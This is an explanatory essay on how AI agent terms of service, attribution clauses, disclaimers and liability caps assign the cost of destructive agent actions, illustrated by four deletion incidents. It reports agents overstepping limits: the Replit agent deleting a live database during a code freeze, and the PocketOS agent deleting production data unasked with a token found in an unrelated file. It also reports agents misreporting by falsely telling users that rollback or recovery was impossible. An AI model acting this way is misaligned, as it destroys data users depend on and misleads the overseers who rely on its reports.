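# How AI agent license terms and disclaimers allocate liability for destructive actions

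## What destructive agent actions are and who can end up paying for them

An AI agent is an AI system that completes a task by taking steps on its own, such as running commands or clicking through websites. Programmers use agents to write and deploy software, and other people use them to sort files or fill in forms. Agents sometimes delete a database, corrupt files or enter a computer system without permission. These are destructive actions, whether or not anyone intended them. The companies that sell agents publish terms of use that settle in advance, as far as a contract can, who pays for the damage. These terms mostly leave the cost with the user. How far courts will enforce them, and whether they weaken the companies' incentive to build safer agents, both depend on what goes wrong.

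### From suggesting a command to running it

A language model on its own only produces text. If someone asks a chatbot how to free up disk space, it writes a command, and the person decides whether to run it. A coding agent removes that step. Software around the model finds the commands in its output, runs them, and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces the next command. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it, so one request can set off hundreds of commands. A computer-use agent works the same way, except that the model receives screenshots and its output becomes mouse clicks and keystrokes. Many of these products can ask for approval before a risky step, but users can often switch approvals off, and an agent saves little time if it asks about every step.

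How much harm an agent can do depends largely on the credentials it can use. A credential is a password, a key or a token (a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password). A server accepts it as proof that a request comes from someone entitled to make it, but can't check whether the human wanted that request made. An agent on a laptop usually runs with its user's own permissions, so it can open the user's files, including any file where the user once saved a token. A bad suggestion has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent can run a bad command itself and damage anything that the most permissive credential it finds allows it to change.

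Telling an agent to leave something alone does not narrow what it can reach. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) argues that withholding write access to a file is a stronger guarantee than an instruction not to touch it. The instruction only makes the agent less likely to try a forbidden command, which would fail if the agent lacked write access.

### Four deletions

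In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build and run applications by describing them. According to Fortune, which drew on Lemkin's posts and Replit's reply, Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which barred changes to the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The freeze seems to have had no technical enforcement. The agent could still write to the live database, and it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin, wrongly, that the platform's rollback function would not work, and he recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes that included automatically separating development and live databases.

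The DataTalks.Club case is less clear-cut because the human was involved in nearly every step. Alexey Grigorev ran an online course platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud hosting business. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS. Fortune (2026) traced the disaster to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake started it, but Grigorev's own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata), shows that the disaster also required a second mistake.

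Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description and keeps a "state file" listing what it has built. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the account as empty and the agent started creating things that already existed. Grigorev stopped it and told it to find and delete only the duplicates. He also copied the Terraform folder from his old computer so that the agent could compare the original resources with the duplicates. The agent unpacked the folder, replaced the current state file with the old one, and said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command, which removes whatever the state file lists. Because the old file listed the live course platform, the command deleted the network, the servers, the automatic snapshots, and two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

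AWS staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of its tables held 1,943,200 rows. To get help quickly, he had moved to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill. He wrote that the incident was his own fault because he had read the message announcing the destroy command and let it run. He had also put both sites into one Terraform setup, against the agent's advice to keep them separate, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Anyone defending against a claim by Grigorev would start with those two facts.

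Losses like those in both cases can also happen to a person working alone. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported that he lost a year of constitutional law notes and his entire current syllabus. He returned to a message, printed in Polish in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), that described the files as impossible to restore. He recovered everything from earlier versions kept by Dropbox, the storage service that held his files. The agent evidently had permission to delete files in that storage. The rest of its access is unknown because, as Cross noted, nobody has disclosed which Claude model or interface Baude used. The cause could be a misread instruction, a fault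 in the file-handling software, or permissions wider than he intended, and each would suggest that a different person was at fault.

### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that provides software car rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, it lost its live database in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, it was working on a routine task in "staging", a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

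The agent needed a token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data. The agent sent one request, and Railway's server deleted the volume and its attached backups without asking for confirmation. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old.

Railway's account differs on some points that matter for blame. Abdelwahab wrote for the company, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the request was properly authenticated and that the server treated it like any automated script. Crane had complained that every Railway token carries full powers. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens did exist, but PocketOS's had the broadest scope available, and Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the choice clear. Crane had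 also written that the backups sat in the same volume as the data. Railway did keep separate disaster backups off-site, though the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. A person who deleted the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The route the agent took had no such delay, but Railway has since added one.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. The outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

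Crane emphasized the agent's response when asked for an explanation, which listed safety rules it had broken. This is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model asked to account for a mistake generates a plausible account. In two of these four cases, the agent also said the data could not be recovered, which was false. The response is more useful as a record of the instructions in force. One rule it quoted was "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is software for tracking versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a database volume at a hosting company, though most people would say its intent plainly did. Crane also pointed to Cursor's documentation, which advertised guardrails able to stop commands that could destroy production environments. Because the seller made that statement, it carries more legal weight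 than anything the agent wrote afterwards.

### The parties

PocketOS is the customer. It accepted Cursor's terms and set the agent to work. The tool vendor, here Cursor, sells the agent software built around a model. The model provider, here Anthropic, trains and serves the model. "Provider" covers both where the difference does not matter. Railway is the host. The car rental firms are PocketOS's clients, and the firms' own clients came to collect cars that Saturday and found that the desk had no record of them.

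The company that sold PocketOS the agent had not trained the model that ran it. Cursor belonged to Anysphere in April 2026, and the model came from Anthropic, a separate company and a competitor. Fortune (2026), reporting Anysphere's sale to SpaceX for $60 billion in stock, listed Anthropic among the rivals the purchase was meant to challenge. The sale closed on 14 August, nearly four months after the deletion (Cursor, 2026).

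The same company can fill more than one role, as the other incidents show.

| Incident | Customer | Tool vendor | Model provider | Host | Others with a stake in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Jason Lemkin | Replit | Not named in Fortune's report | Replit | Executives and companies in the records |
| DataTalks.Club | Alexey Grigorev | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS | People taking the courses |
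| PocketOS | PocketOS | Anysphere (Cursor) | Anthropic | Railway | Car rental firms and their customers |
| Law professor | William Baude | Not disclosed | Anthropic | Dropbox | His students |

Grigorev had one company to complain to about the agent, while PocketOS had two. PocketOS's host also had failings, and each of these three companies could blame the other two and PocketOS.

### Contract and tort

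An AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so it cannot be sued, and a person or company must bear any loss it causes. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, whoever suffers the loss bears it unless they can show a legal reason why someone else should pay. For lost data, that reason usually comes from contract or tort law.

A contract claim rests on a promise. If a vendor's software doesn't do what the vendor promised, the customer can claim the money needed to put it in the position it would have been in had the vendor kept that promise. The customer generally doesn't have to show that the vendor was careless. But the loss must be of a kind the parties could have foreseen when they made the contract, and the customer can't recover for harm it could reasonably have avoided after the breach. As a rule, only the parties to a contract can sue under it. They can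 also agree to change nearly all of these rules, and providers' terms do so at length.

Tort is the law of wrongs that people can commit against each other without any agreement between them. Its workhorse is negligence. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. For what counts as reasonable, American lawyers often start from a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

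B < P × L.

In an invented example, a confirmation step costs a host $50,000 a year to build and run. Without it, there is a 1% chance each year of deletions that cost customers a total of $20 million. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, four times the cost of the step, so a host that skips it is negligent. If the step would prevent only some of the deletions, only that part of the expected loss counts. Courts seldom have figures this precise, and juries mostly hear about what a reasonable person would do.

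The formula applies to everyone who could have taken a precaution, which makes PocketOS a hard case. Railway could have put its 48-hour delay on every route to deletion. Cursor could have blocked the command or held it for approval. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data with a different company and kept a powerful token out of a file the agent could read, although Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew how powerful the token was. Most US states would reduce PocketOS's damages by its share of the fault. A few would bar a negligence claim entirely if the claimant was at all at fault.

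Under strict liability, someone can owe compensation however careful they were. A tiger's keeper must pay for the harm it does, even if the cage was good. Makers of defective products can be similarly liable, though the injured person must prove the defect. Suppose a model provider tests its model as thoroughly as anyone could ask, and the agent still deletes a database once in ten million tasks. The provider would owe nothing for that deletion under negligence, but would have to pay under true strict liability. A victim claiming negligence must also show what the provider should have done differently, which is difficult when the fault lies somewhere in a trained model and the provider holds the evidence. It is disputed whether an agent is a "product" under product liability law, and whether lost data is a kind of damage that law covers.

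### Whose loss it is

All four victims got their data back, so their remaining losses are mostly time and disruption. PocketOS's loss includes that weekend's emergency work and a mismatch between its payment records and its restored database, which Crane at first expected to take weeks to fix. Any subscribers who left would add to that loss. The rental firms had a separate loss because they spent a Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails for customers who were already at the counter.

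The rental firms had a contract with PocketOS but never accepted Cursor's or Anthropic's terms, so they are third parties to those providers. They could claim against PocketOS for failing to provide the service they paid for, subject to PocketOS's own terms. PocketOS would then try to recover the money from Cursor or Railway, and its contracts with them would determine whether it could. The firms could also sue the providers directly in tort. The providers' terms would not bind them, but American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial harm.

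If PocketOS and Cursor had a contract with no term about liability, the law would fill some of the gap. For sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that almost every US state has adopted, adds an implied promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. For services, courts commonly imply a duty to use reasonable care. Software rented over the internet doesn't fit neatly into either category, and courts have disagreed about which one software in general belongs to. PocketOS would have an arguable case under either rule, because a coding agent that deletes a live database, unasked, during a routine test task is hard to describe as fit for its purpose. Cursor would point to the stray token and the old backups. If PocketOS won, it could claim the cost of the reconstruction and probably some lost business, because a vendor of coding tools can foresee that a company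 without its database cannot do business.

PocketOS would have a weaker claim against Anthropic. It reached the model through Cursor, so unless it had also accepted Anthropic's terms, it had no contract with Anthropic to sue under. It would have to sue in tort, where courts would be as reluctant to compensate its financial loss as its clients' losses. So even without disclaimers, the customer would bear part of the risk. But it would have an arguable claim against the tool vendor, and the vendor's terms are meant to remove or limit that claim.

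## Clauses that make the agent's actions the user's responsibility

A provider's terms usually establish who is responsible for the agent's actions before they limit what the provider might owe. An attribution clause makes those actions the customer's responsibility. It differs from a disclaimer, in which the provider promises nothing about quality, and from a cap, which limits what the provider would pay. An attribution clause doesn't mention money, but a provider facing a complaint about a deleted database can argue that the customer agreed to be responsible for the deletion. The strength of that argument depends on the clause's wording.

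### The wordings

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, cover individual plans such as Claude Pro. They define "Actions" as steps the service takes "on your behalf", such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems, "based on your Inputs". Users are responsible for their inputs and for "all Actions". They also acknowledge that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and agree not to rely on an Action without independently confirming its accuracy. Users can check text before they use it, but a deleted file is already gone by the time there is anything to check. If William Baude, the law professor who lost his lecture notes, was on an individual plan, he had accepted these terms. Companies that use the model through an API key fall under Anthropic's separate commercial terms.

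Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, deals with agents more directly. It leaves users to decide what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and makes them responsible for the actions it takes "on your behalf". Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. This resembles the duty of reasonable care in negligence, except that the user owes it to the provider. If a user left an agent unsupervised overnight with a live database and then complained about the damage, OpenAI would probably respond that the user had broken the contract first.

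Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for Cursor makes users bear "all risks associated with" their use of any "Suggestions", meaning the code, outputs or other functions that the service returns. The document is undated, but *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) dates this wording to 19 June 2025. The terms use the product's older name; *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November that it is now called Grok Build. A separate clause applies to users who turn on a feature that runs code without asking for confirmation. They assume all the risks of doing so, expressly including data loss, and must arrange safeguards, testing and monitoring.

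PocketOS, the car rental software company that lost its live database, may have accepted a different version of the terms in April. If the wording was the same, a lot would depend on whether PocketOS had switched that feature on. If it hadn't, Anysphere would have to rely on the general clause, and PocketOS could argue that it never "used" a suggestion that the agent produced and carried out by itself.

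Replit publishes the most detailed division of duties, an undated table in its documentation titled *Replit shared responsibility model*. Replit takes responsibility for generating code, for the software around the model and for backing up the databases it manages for live apps. The user is responsible for the prompts, for reviewing the code and for approving sensitive actions that the agent proposes. Under that table, Jason Lemkin's loss at SaaStr would fall at least partly on Replit, because a user cannot approve a deletion that the agent never proposed. But the table is only documentation, and it also makes users responsible for complying with Replit's terms of service. Replit revised those terms effective 3 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

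Other companies still use wording that suits software which only suggests code, because it assumes that a person receives the output and then acts on it. GitHub's Copilot terms leave the customer with "all responsibility for Your Code", including any suggestions the customer puts into it, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Customer Responsibility for All Code*. GitHub has archived those terms. According to its *Customer terms*, they apply to business licences bought directly from GitHub before 5 March 2026, and a newer document covers its generative AI services. An undated Google notice makes users responsible for "your use of suggested code". Amazon's service terms in 2025 made customers responsible for decisions and actions based on their use of its AI services. The undated *Master Services Agreement* from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is broader and makes the customer responsible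 for "all uses" of the service.

Cline is a coding agent that runs inside a programmer's editor. Cline's *Terms of Service* (2025), last modified on 25 September 2025, make users solely responsible for their "User Content", which includes terminal output, and for the consequences of sharing it. They also describe Cline as a "passive conduit" for what users publish online. This older language might suit a website that hosts other people's posts, but it fits Cline badly because Cline runs commands on the user's computer.

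### Treude's comparison

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 documents from nine providers, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses by whether they covered ownership of the output, responsibility and liability, use of data, or automated and delegated work, discussing ambiguous clauses until they agreed. Across the nine providers, users get both rights in the output and responsibility for whether it is correct and lawful. Providers differ more on indemnities (promises to pay the other side's losses), liability caps and data. Most of the documents assume that a human is supervising, though Anthropic's definition of Actions anticipates software acting by itself.

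Treude concludes that the terms treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent and so collapse "delegation" into "use". Unlike someone using a tool, someone who delegates leaves part of the decision about what to do to another. Treude proposes that researchers model responsibility separately for starting an action, approving a plan, executing a change and deploying it. This would distinguish two incidents that most current wordings treat alike. Alexey Grigorev, who lost his course platform, read the message announcing the destroy command and let it run, so he would be responsible for the approval. At PocketOS, nobody had requested or approved a deletion.

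The study covers less than the number of documents suggests. For Amazon, it includes only a 2023 service level agreement for CodeWhisperer, an older coding assistant, and such agreements mainly concern uptime. It includes nothing from Cognition. For Anthropic, it includes the consumer terms and the acceptable use policy, but not the commercial terms that many businesses accept. Treude calls the findings preliminary and offers no legal interpretation, so they show what providers wrote, not what a court would enforce. The OpenAI service terms in the study date from January 2026. The November version addresses part of Treude's criticism by treating access, authority and oversight separately, but it still makes the user responsible for the result.

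### Agency law and electronic agents

The word "agent" can be confused with the term used in the law of agency. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. What the agent does within their authority binds the principal. Suppose a shop owner tells an employee to order 50 chairs and the employee orders 500. The owner must pay for all 500 if the owner's conduct gave the seller good reason to think the employee was authorized to place such an order. Otherwise, the owner can usually refuse unless they later approve the order. Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes including acts the employer had forbidden.

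Agency law does not apply directly to a coding agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. An attribution clause instead makes the user responsible by contract, and it can cover actions outside the agent's authority. Under agency law, a principal can sue an agent who ignored instructions. But a customer whose AI agent ignores instructions can seek compensation only from the companies that supplied it, which the clause protects.

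The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every U.S. state except New York has adopted, calls a program that makes contracts an "electronic agent". Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. If an AI agent orders 500 chairs from an online shop's software, the user cannot escape the contract merely because nobody looked at the order.

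Section 10 lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent undo the transaction if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must promptly tell the other side, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot agree to remove this right. The rule suits a person who types 500 instead of 50 into a shop's order form, but it fits poorly when the user's own agent makes the error. It would not apply if the agent had clicked through a confirmation page that gave a real chance to correct the order, and the user would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

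Neither section determines who pays for a deleted database, because a deletion is not an agreement. Even for purchases, where the statute helps most, practice is unsettled. OpenAI makes users responsible for transactions its agents carry out for them. Yet TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues* reports that Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan Chase's global head of merchant services, said it was unclear who must fix the problem when an agent buys something nobody asked for.

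### Answering to outsiders

A business may be responsible for what its software does even without an attribution clause. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a dispute over advice from a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot also linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

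The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on) and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

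PocketOS is in a similar position with the car rental firms, and blaming Cursor would not help it against their claims. The comparison is limited, because this tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and a false statement about fares is a different kind of wrong from the loss of data. The tribunal also had no reason to consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from a software supplier. California has since passed a law that takes a similar approach. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code bars those who develop, modify or use an AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

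### Clauses written by the sites that agents visit

Companies have also begun to write attribution clauses for AI agents that visit their systems. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require any agent on the bank's systems to identify itself and to answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. Whoever uses or allows the agent is responsible for errors it makes by misreading instructions, and also "if it performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". The clause, which is undated, sets aside the limit that agency law places on a principal's responsibility.

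The bank has a better reason for such a clause than a provider does. It did not build the agent and cannot see its instructions, whereas the person who sent the agent at least chose it and gave it a task. But the bank's clause could be harder to enforce, because the bank treats anyone who accesses its website as having agreed to the terms, and a court might hesitate to bind a person when only their software accessed the site.

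Hosting companies are doing something similar. In a notice reposted under the title *Updates to legal terms*, the website and application host Vercel announced changes to clarify "shared responsibility" when AI acts on a customer's account. The notice covers Vercel's own AI and any third-party tool the customer has connected. With such a host, a customer in PocketOS's position could face separate terms from the tool vendor and the host about the same deletion.

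Some vendors go as far as JPMorgan Chase does, but for AI features in their own products. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*, a blog post from a company that sells monitoring of such terms, quotes a clause in which Docker, whose software packages and runs programs, disclaims liability for an AI agent's acts "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". At least one large vendor that sells agents seems to accept some liability. By PromptArmor's reading, Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, is still liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence, meaning a serious departure from ordinary care.

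### An act the user had forbidden

Suppose a user tells an agent in writing not to delete anything, and it deletes a database anyway, much as happened to Lemkin during his code freeze. Whether the user is responsible for the deletion depends on how each set of terms connects the agent's actions to the user.

| Terms | What connects the act to the user | A deletion the user had forbidden |
|---|---|---|
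| Anthropic | The act was "on your behalf" and "based on your Inputs" | Arguable either way |
| OpenAI | The act was "on your behalf" | Arguable, and OpenAI could also question the user's oversight |
| Anysphere | The user switched on automatic execution | Covered if the feature was on |
| JPMorgan Chase | The user used or allowed the agent | Covered, if it happened on the bank's systems |

Under Anthropic's terms, a user could argue that an agent doing what the user had forbidden is not acting "on your behalf" in the ordinary sense of those words. Anthropic could reply that the phrase describes the whole job, which the user's inputs had started. It could add that users acknowledge that Actions may not operate as intended, a warning that would be pointless if an unintended act did not count as an Action.

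That reply works well for accidents, such as when an agent deletes the wrong folder because two have similar names. It is weaker when the agent violated an express prohibition. JPMorgan Chase mentions unintended actions separately from actions that exceed the agent's authority, which suggests that a careful drafter distinguishes them. American courts also tend to read ambiguous standard terms against the company that wrote them. The user probably has the slightly better argument, but the case would be close.

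Even if a user successfully argued that a deletion was not an Action, Anthropic's disclaimers and limits on liability would still apply. Those terms, which come later in the same document, cover "the Services" as well as Actions, and the deletion would still be something the service did.

A dispute with OpenAI would probably shift to the user's oversight of the agent. A written prohibition is a clear instruction, but it leaves the agent's access in place, and OpenAI also expects "appropriate limits". The company could argue that the user should have withheld permission to delete. That argument is fair when the user controls the permissions, but it would have been weak against Lemkin, even if Replit's terms had contained such a duty, because Replit ran the platform and did not yet separate development and live databases automatically.

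### Whether the user gives up a claim against the provider

"You are responsible" can mean that outsiders should bring their claims to the user, or that the user has no claim against the provider. The difference matters to a customer who has lost a database. The wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms favours the first meaning.

Anthropic's clause on ownership of inputs begins "As between you and Anthropic", a phrase lawyers use to settle a matter between the two parties. The sentence on responsibility for Actions is in the same paragraph but lacks that phrase. Similarly, OpenAI's terms make people who build custom versions of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for them "as between you and OpenAI", but the section on agents uses neither expression. The companies evidently can allocate responsibility between themselves and their users when they want to. Both readings of "responsible" remain possible,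 but a court would also notice that Anthropic excludes its own liability at length in a separate section, which it would hardly need to do if the word already barred every claim.

Anysphere's clause on automatic execution is closer to a waiver, because a person who assumes all the risks of an activity normally gives up claims arising from it. But Texas law governs the terms, and Texas courts enforce an advance release of a company's own negligence only if the contract states that intention specifically and conspicuously. The clause does not mention negligence, so Anysphere would have to rely on its general limits on liability, which do mention it.

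Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, makes a broader case for leaving responsibility with the user. Burgess uses promise theory, which analyses cooperation between independent parties and holds whoever accepts a service responsible for that choice. Accepting the terms therefore moves responsibility for safe use to the end user, and only serious bugs remain unavoidably the provider's. This is a theory of causes, not a statement of law. It also protects the tool vendor less than it first appears to, because Burgess holds that the software around a model is responsible when it acts on the model's reply, however inappropriate, and is responsible for shielding the end user from harm. On that view, Cursor was responsible for its own decision to send the deletion request to Railway. PocketOS could also argue that deleting a live database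 during a routine test task is a serious bug.

A clause can weaken the user's position even if it waives none of the user's rights. A user who has acknowledged that an agent may not operate as intended will find it harder to show that the vendor promised otherwise. A user who agreed to supervise the agent but didn't will have to explain why, and in a negligence claim that failure could increase the user's share of the fault.

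## Warranty disclaimers, excluded losses and damage caps

An attribution clause may leave the customer with a claim, but three other terms reduce what that claim is worth. Providers usually disclaim warranties, which are promises about the product, by supplying it "as is". An exclusion of losses bars claims for whole kinds of loss, such as lost profits or lost data. A liability cap limits the total the provider can owe, usually to the fees for a set number of months.

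Providers use all three together. The disclaimer can leave the customer with no broken promise to sue over, though a negligence claim may remain. If the customer does have a claim, the exclusion and the cap determine its value. Let D be the damages the law would otherwise award, E the part of D that the terms exclude, and C the cap. The most the customer can recover is

min(D − E, C).

If a customer loses $50,000 and the terms cap damages at $1,200, the customer gets at most $1,200, even if the terms exclude none of the loss. If the terms exclude the whole loss, the customer gets nothing, whatever the cap.

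### Promises that the law adds to a sale

Disclaimers mainly target unstated promises that American law adds to a sale. Under section 2-314 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant impliedly promises that goods are "merchantable", which mostly means fit for their ordinary purposes. Section 2-315 adds a promise that the goods are fit for the buyer's particular purpose, if the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement to choose suitable goods. If PocketOS had asked Cursor's sales staff for an agent that could work safely near a live database, and they had recommended one, PocketOS could have relied on this section. But people who buy a coding agent through a web page usually don't tell the vendor what they need it for.

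Section 2-316 lets the seller disclaim both implied warranties. A written disclaimer of merchantability must use that word and be conspicuous, meaning a reasonable person ought to notice it. A disclaimer of fitness must be in writing and conspicuous but needs no particular wording. The phrase "as is" can also remove all implied warranties, unless the circumstances indicate otherwise.

Anthropic's consumer terms follow these rules closely. They name the warranties of merchantability and fitness, use the words "as is", and apply the disclaimer to both the service and the agent's Actions. They state that the capital letters are there "to make sure that you see it". OpenAI and Anysphere also name both warranties and write their disclaimers in capitals. If a court enforced the disclaimer, PocketOS could not argue that its agent was unfit for its ordinary purpose.

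### Whether an agent counts as goods

These sections apply directly only to goods, which the Code defines as movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court held that software could qualify. It compared a program on a disk to a compact disc, which is a good even though the music recorded on it is not. Several courts have extended this reasoning to downloaded programs. Hosted software fits the definition less easily because the customer gets access to a program but no copy. The law on hosted software is unsettled, although treating it as a service seems more natural.

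Coding agents combine a software product with a service. The user typically installs a program, which sends text to a model on the provider's servers and runs the commands that come back. For mixed transactions, most courts ask which part predominates. Customers pay mainly for the model's work, so a court would probably call the whole transaction a service. A customer could reply that the installed program ran the destructive command. The distinction matters less for OpenAI, whose service terms treat downloaded software as part of the service, subject to the same disclaimers and limits.

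If an agent is a service, the implied warranties in sections 2-314 and 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code do not arise, and by default the provider usually owes the customer only a duty of reasonable care. But courts sometimes apply the Code's rules to services by analogy, and providers write their terms as if the Code might apply. The Code's rules on express warranties and limited remedies are therefore the best guide to how a dispute would be resolved.

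### Safety claims as express warranties

Under section 2-313, a seller's promise or factual statement about the goods creates an express warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller doesn't use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. General praise doesn't create a warranty. A court could test a claim that a product blocks a particular kind of command, but not Anthropic's statement, just before its disclaimers, that its team works hard to provide great services.

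Express warranties are harder to disclaim than implied ones. Under Section 2-316, courts must read a promise and a disclaimer as consistent wherever that is reasonable, and otherwise the promise prevails. A vendor therefore can't state in its contract that an agent will always ask before deleting a database and then cancel the statement with a general disclaimer.

Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, could point to Cursor's documentation, which had advertised guardrails that can stop destructive commands. That claim is specific and describes the danger PocketOS met. Anysphere would have two good replies. First, guardrails that can stop destructive commands may not stop all of them, so one failure doesn't prove the claim false. Second, if the parties meant their written contract to be complete, section 2-202 of the Code excludes earlier statements that would add to it. Anysphere's terms for individuals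 contain a clause making them the "entire and exclusive" agreement, and they also disclaim express warranties.

PocketOS would have a stronger position under Anysphere's business contract, the *Master Services Agreement*. Anysphere warrants there that the service will perform "substantially in accordance with the Documentation", which includes its manuals and guides. A guardrail described in them would be part of the contract's own warranty, so section 2-202 would not exclude it, though the argument about the word "able" would remain.

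The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* includes a similar warranty, but Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do not. Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to enter the contract and that doing so won't violate its corporate rules. On these standard terms, a business gets a promise about how the product will perform if it runs Claude through Cursor, but not if it buys Claude Code directly from Anthropic.

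### Limited remedies and their "essential purpose"

Even if a customer proves that a vendor broke a warranty, the contract may limit the remedy. Section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code allows a seller, for example, to offer only to repair the goods or refund the price. If circumstances cause an exclusive remedy to "fail of its essential purpose", the buyer can use the Code's ordinary remedies instead. The usual example is a seller who offers only repair and then can't repair the goods.

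In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), a federal appeals court applied this rule to software under California law. The vendor had agreed to correct faults in a program for medical laboratories, and the contract limited the vendor's liability to the price. The program never worked properly. The court treated the program as goods. Because the vendor's failure was so fundamental, it let the customer recover consequential damages that the contract excluded. Many other courts treat such an exclusion as a separate term that still applies when a promise to repair fails.

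California law governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms, but a user who lost data would have trouble relying on *RRX*. Neither company offers to repair or restore anything, so no such remedy can fail. A cap doesn't fail merely because it is low, since the provider can still pay it. Several drafters also anticipated the argument, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms and both of Anysphere's contracts apply their limits even if a remedy fails of its essential purpose.

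The user has a better argument under the official comment to section 2-719, which says that a sales contract must leave at least a minimum adequate remedy. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude all damages, including direct damages, as far as the law allows, so a user could argue that they leave no remedy. Anthropic could answer that its damage cap, which is $100 for a user on a free plan, provides a fallback.

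### Direct and consequential loss

Most exclusions distinguish between direct and consequential loss. Direct loss is what a breach would ordinarily cost any customer, mainly the difference in value between what the seller promised and what it delivered. Consequential loss depends on the customer's own circumstances. In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), the English case behind the distinction, a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late to the engineers who were making its replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the lost profits because a delayed shaft would not normally stop a mill and the carrier had no notice that this one would.

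By default, a customer can recover consequential loss that the seller had reason to foresee, which would include business that PocketOS lost while its database was gone. A clause that excludes consequential loss prevents the customer from recovering it, even if the seller foresaw it.

When an agent deletes a database, the fee paid for the failed agent is a direct loss, and revenue from customers who later leave is almost always a consequential one. The cost of rebuilding the data could be classed as either. The vendor can cite section 2-715 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which lists damage to property caused by a breach of warranty as consequential, though it is disputed whether data counts as property. The customer can reply that the cost is direct because it is an ordinary result of the breach, since anyone whose database an agent deletes will have to rebuild it.

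*Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016) suggests how a court might decide. Hackers breached an email marketing company's systems, and a customer sought damages for the lost value of its mailing list. A federal appeals court held that this loss was consequential, and therefore excluded, because the customer had bought email marketing, not safekeeping for the list. The reasoning carries over to agents, although the case applied Georgia law and concerned exposed rather than deleted data.

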